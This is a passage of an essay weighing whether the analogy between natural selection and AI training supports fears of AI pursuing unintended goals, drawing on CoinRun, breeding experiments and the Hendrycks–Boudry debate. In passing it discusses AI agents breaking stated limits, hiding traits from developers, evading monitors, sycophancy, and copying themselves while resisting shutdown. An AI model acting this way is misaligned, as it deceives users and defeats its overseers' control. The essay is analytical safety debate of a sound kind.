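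This is a better way to predict behaviour, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. If critics define the criterion as whatever behaviour was selected, almost any failure in a new environment counts as success. One could equally say that selection favoured mayflies that lay their eggs on surfaces that reflect strongly polarised light. Mayflies still do that, and on asphalt the eggs die. The CoinRun agent also kept doing what training had strengthened when it ran past the coin.

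In CoinRun, the agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was fixed. This weakens the related argument that training should be more reliable than selection because developers can keep the criterion fixed.

The amount of feedback may matter more. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* points out that natural selection gives feedback only through which genes become more common, which leaves room for many different drives that happened to help. Developers can supply billions of examples of the behaviour they want, and these narrow down what a system can learn. The dialogue cites a network trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Researchers examined the network and found that it had learned a method for modular addition, which shows that a system sometimes does learn what its developers trained it to do.

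The pessimist replies that developers have trained language models to seem good to people, and that early humans would also have seemed to be pursuing as many descendants as possible. The optimist doubts the claim about early humans, because a careful observer could have predicted that humans with advanced technology would care about sex, sugar and fun. The optimist also argues that language models get most of their abilities from imitating human text, and that a little reinforcement learning afterwards only steers them. That argument is less reassuring for agents that developers train heavily on task rewards, as Shen's experiments showed.

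### Is selective breeding a closer comparison?

Selective breeding may be a better model of AI training than natural selection is. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and can control the conditions they live in, just as developers choose the reward and the training tasks. The comparison is also more hopeful, because dogs are mostly friendly to people. The optimist in the dialogue expects that dogs bred for both intelligence and loyalty would stay roughly loyal even as they became smarter than humans.

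The pessimist answers with cases in which selective breeding went wrong. When researchers selected insects for small populations, the insects ate one another's larvae instead of limiting their breeding. When breeders chose the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less.

An invented example shows why. Four calm hens in a cage lay 250 eggs each. If a bully replaces one of them, the bully lays 270, but the other three each lay 50 fewer. A breeder who picks the best layer picks the bully, even though the cage's total has fallen from 1,000 to 870. With four bullies, each hen lays 150 fewer eggs because of the other three, which leaves 120 per hen and a total of 480. The breeder used each hen's own egg count as a proxy for the flock's output, and selecting on that count favored hens that reduced the output.

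Breeding from the cages with the highest total egg production would remove the advantage of bullying. The optimist concludes that breeding surprises people who haven't thought carefully about what they are selecting for, and that careful selection is a solvable engineering problem. But the breeder has to know that hens affect one another to choose the right measure. OpenAI had the same difficulty with thumbs-up ratings, which also seemed sensible to reward.

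Training can shape behavior much more precisely than breeding. Breeding depends on variation that already exists, while gradient updates can adjust every parameter according to its effect on the reward. Training produces language models that write perfect English, but it is hard to imagine breeding an animal that speaks it. The same precision makes it easier to train a system to do whatever the reward measures, even where the reward is mistaken.

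Breeding also leaves older traits in place. Boudry (2025) notes in *The Selfish Machine* that dogs still sometimes bite and livestock fight for their lives despite thousands of years of domestication. AI systems have no wild ancestors, but a language model begins reinforcement learning with habits it picked up from human text. Experiments by Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that later training can make some of these habits more common instead of replacing them.

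The friendliness of dogs is limited evidence about very capable AI systems, because no breeder has produced a dog more intelligent than its owner. Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about AI systems that are more intelligent than humans.

### Would selection among AI systems make them selfish?

The discussion so far has compared training to natural selection. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues separately that AI systems themselves will undergo natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich set out his argument and reply to it.

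The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the traits responsible. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three. There are many different models, companies copy and develop the successful ones, and new models resemble older ones. Since natural selection usually favours selfishness, Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between countries to produce AI systems that seek power and put their own survival first.

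Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have often selected for obedience and gentleness. People may put down a dog that attacks someone, or at least not let it breed. They think the crucial question is who controls reproduction. AI systems are still domesticated in this sense because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release.

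AI development differs from biological evolution in some ways. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so a new model can have features from many lineages. Engineers can also redesign a system completely instead of waiting for small changes to add up.

A "domesticated" AI system can still be dangerous. An army could deliberately select systems that are good at killing, and a system that understood how its developers were selecting might hide traits they would reject. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would already have to be somewhat selfish to do this, so hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. That answers Hendrycks's specific argument but leaves much of the danger. A system could have some other reason to hide things, for example if its training rewarded it for evading a monitor. Boudry and Friederich agree that deceptive AI could be catastrophic even without natural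 selection.

Market competition is the harder test for their view. Boudry argues that fierce competition doesn't have to produce dangerous products, because customers prefer safe ones. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, which Boudry attributes mainly to public fear of radiation.

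In both examples, everybody can see the accidents, and customers aren't the only source of pressure for safety. Boudry describes the rules for nuclear power as draconian, and aviation is heavily regulated too. Customers are much less able to punish harm that they don't notice or that arrives late. People in the trials by Ibrahim and colleagues tended to prefer the sycophantic chatbot, so competition for users could favour sycophancy even if no company wants a sycophantic product.

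Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders deliberately change a breed, from unconscious selection, in which people simply keep the animals they like best and the breed changes anyway. A company that keeps whichever version of a chatbot retains the most users is unconsciously selecting, in Darwin's sense, for everything that retains users. Human control over reproduction rules out blind selection, but people may still not know which traits they are favouring.

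Everyone in this dispute agrees that the danger would be greater if AI systems began to copy themselves without human control, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral". Systems better at spreading and resisting shutdown would then become more common, whatever people wanted. But Boudry and Friederich point out that a sufficiently intelligent system might direct its own development, so the selection would not necessarily be blind.

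Researchers disagree about how soon evolvable AI systems might emerge. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that current trends may soon produce them. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without that control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, such systems could evolve faster than organisms because they could pass on what they had learned and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. The three researchers want people to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

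In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry welcomes the evolutionary approach but thinks the danger is further away than Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. The principle is a reason to keep control of copying even if Boudry is right about the timing, but it isn't evidence that he is wrong.

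### How much of the argument survives?

None of the objections refutes the claim that a process can favour one thing and produce a system that pursues another. But evolution is no longer needed as evidence for it, because the CoinRun results demonstrate it directly, without any dispute about what counts as fitness or whether a modern person is a new training run.

Evolution is a poor guide to how likely such a gap is. Human history is a single case, and selection could hardly have given our ancestors the goal of copying their genes when nobody had the concept of a gene. But a language model can have a good idea of what its developers want before reinforcement learning begins. This might make the intended goal easier to learn, but doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it. The instructions for Shen's agents stated the limits, and training on task reward still made the agents more likely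 to break them.

Direct experiments give more useful predictions than human evolution does. They suggest that it matters which behaviours the model already had, which of them earned reward, and how often training included situations where the intended goal and its proxies call for different behaviour. We could not have learned from human evolution how common such situations need to be, or that the answer differs so much between CoinRun and the later maze tasks.

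The size of the gap is the weakest part of the argument because it depends so heavily on the choice of measure. The gap is enormous if we count copies of genes. A man could have far more descendants by donating to sperm banks as often as possible, but very few men try, even when they understand this. If we instead look at the traits that selection favoured, such as wanting food, sex and healthy children, the gap is modest. We therefore can't use the human case to predict how far an AI system would depart from its developers' intentions.

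The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* argues that even a small error in an AI system's goals would be fatal. If a good future requires specifying those goals to a precision of 100 bits, then only about one in 10³⁰ possible sets of goals is good enough, and training that makes a system somewhat more humanlike gains only a few of those bits. The optimist suspects that a much wider range of goals would be acceptable. The 100-bit figure is an assumption, and we can't check it by studying evolution.

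Yudkowsky and Soares may be right about the danger, but the analogy with natural selection isn't enough to establish their conclusion. They would need evidence from AI systems that the learned goals differ greatly from the intended ones, and that developers would fail to notice or correct this in time.
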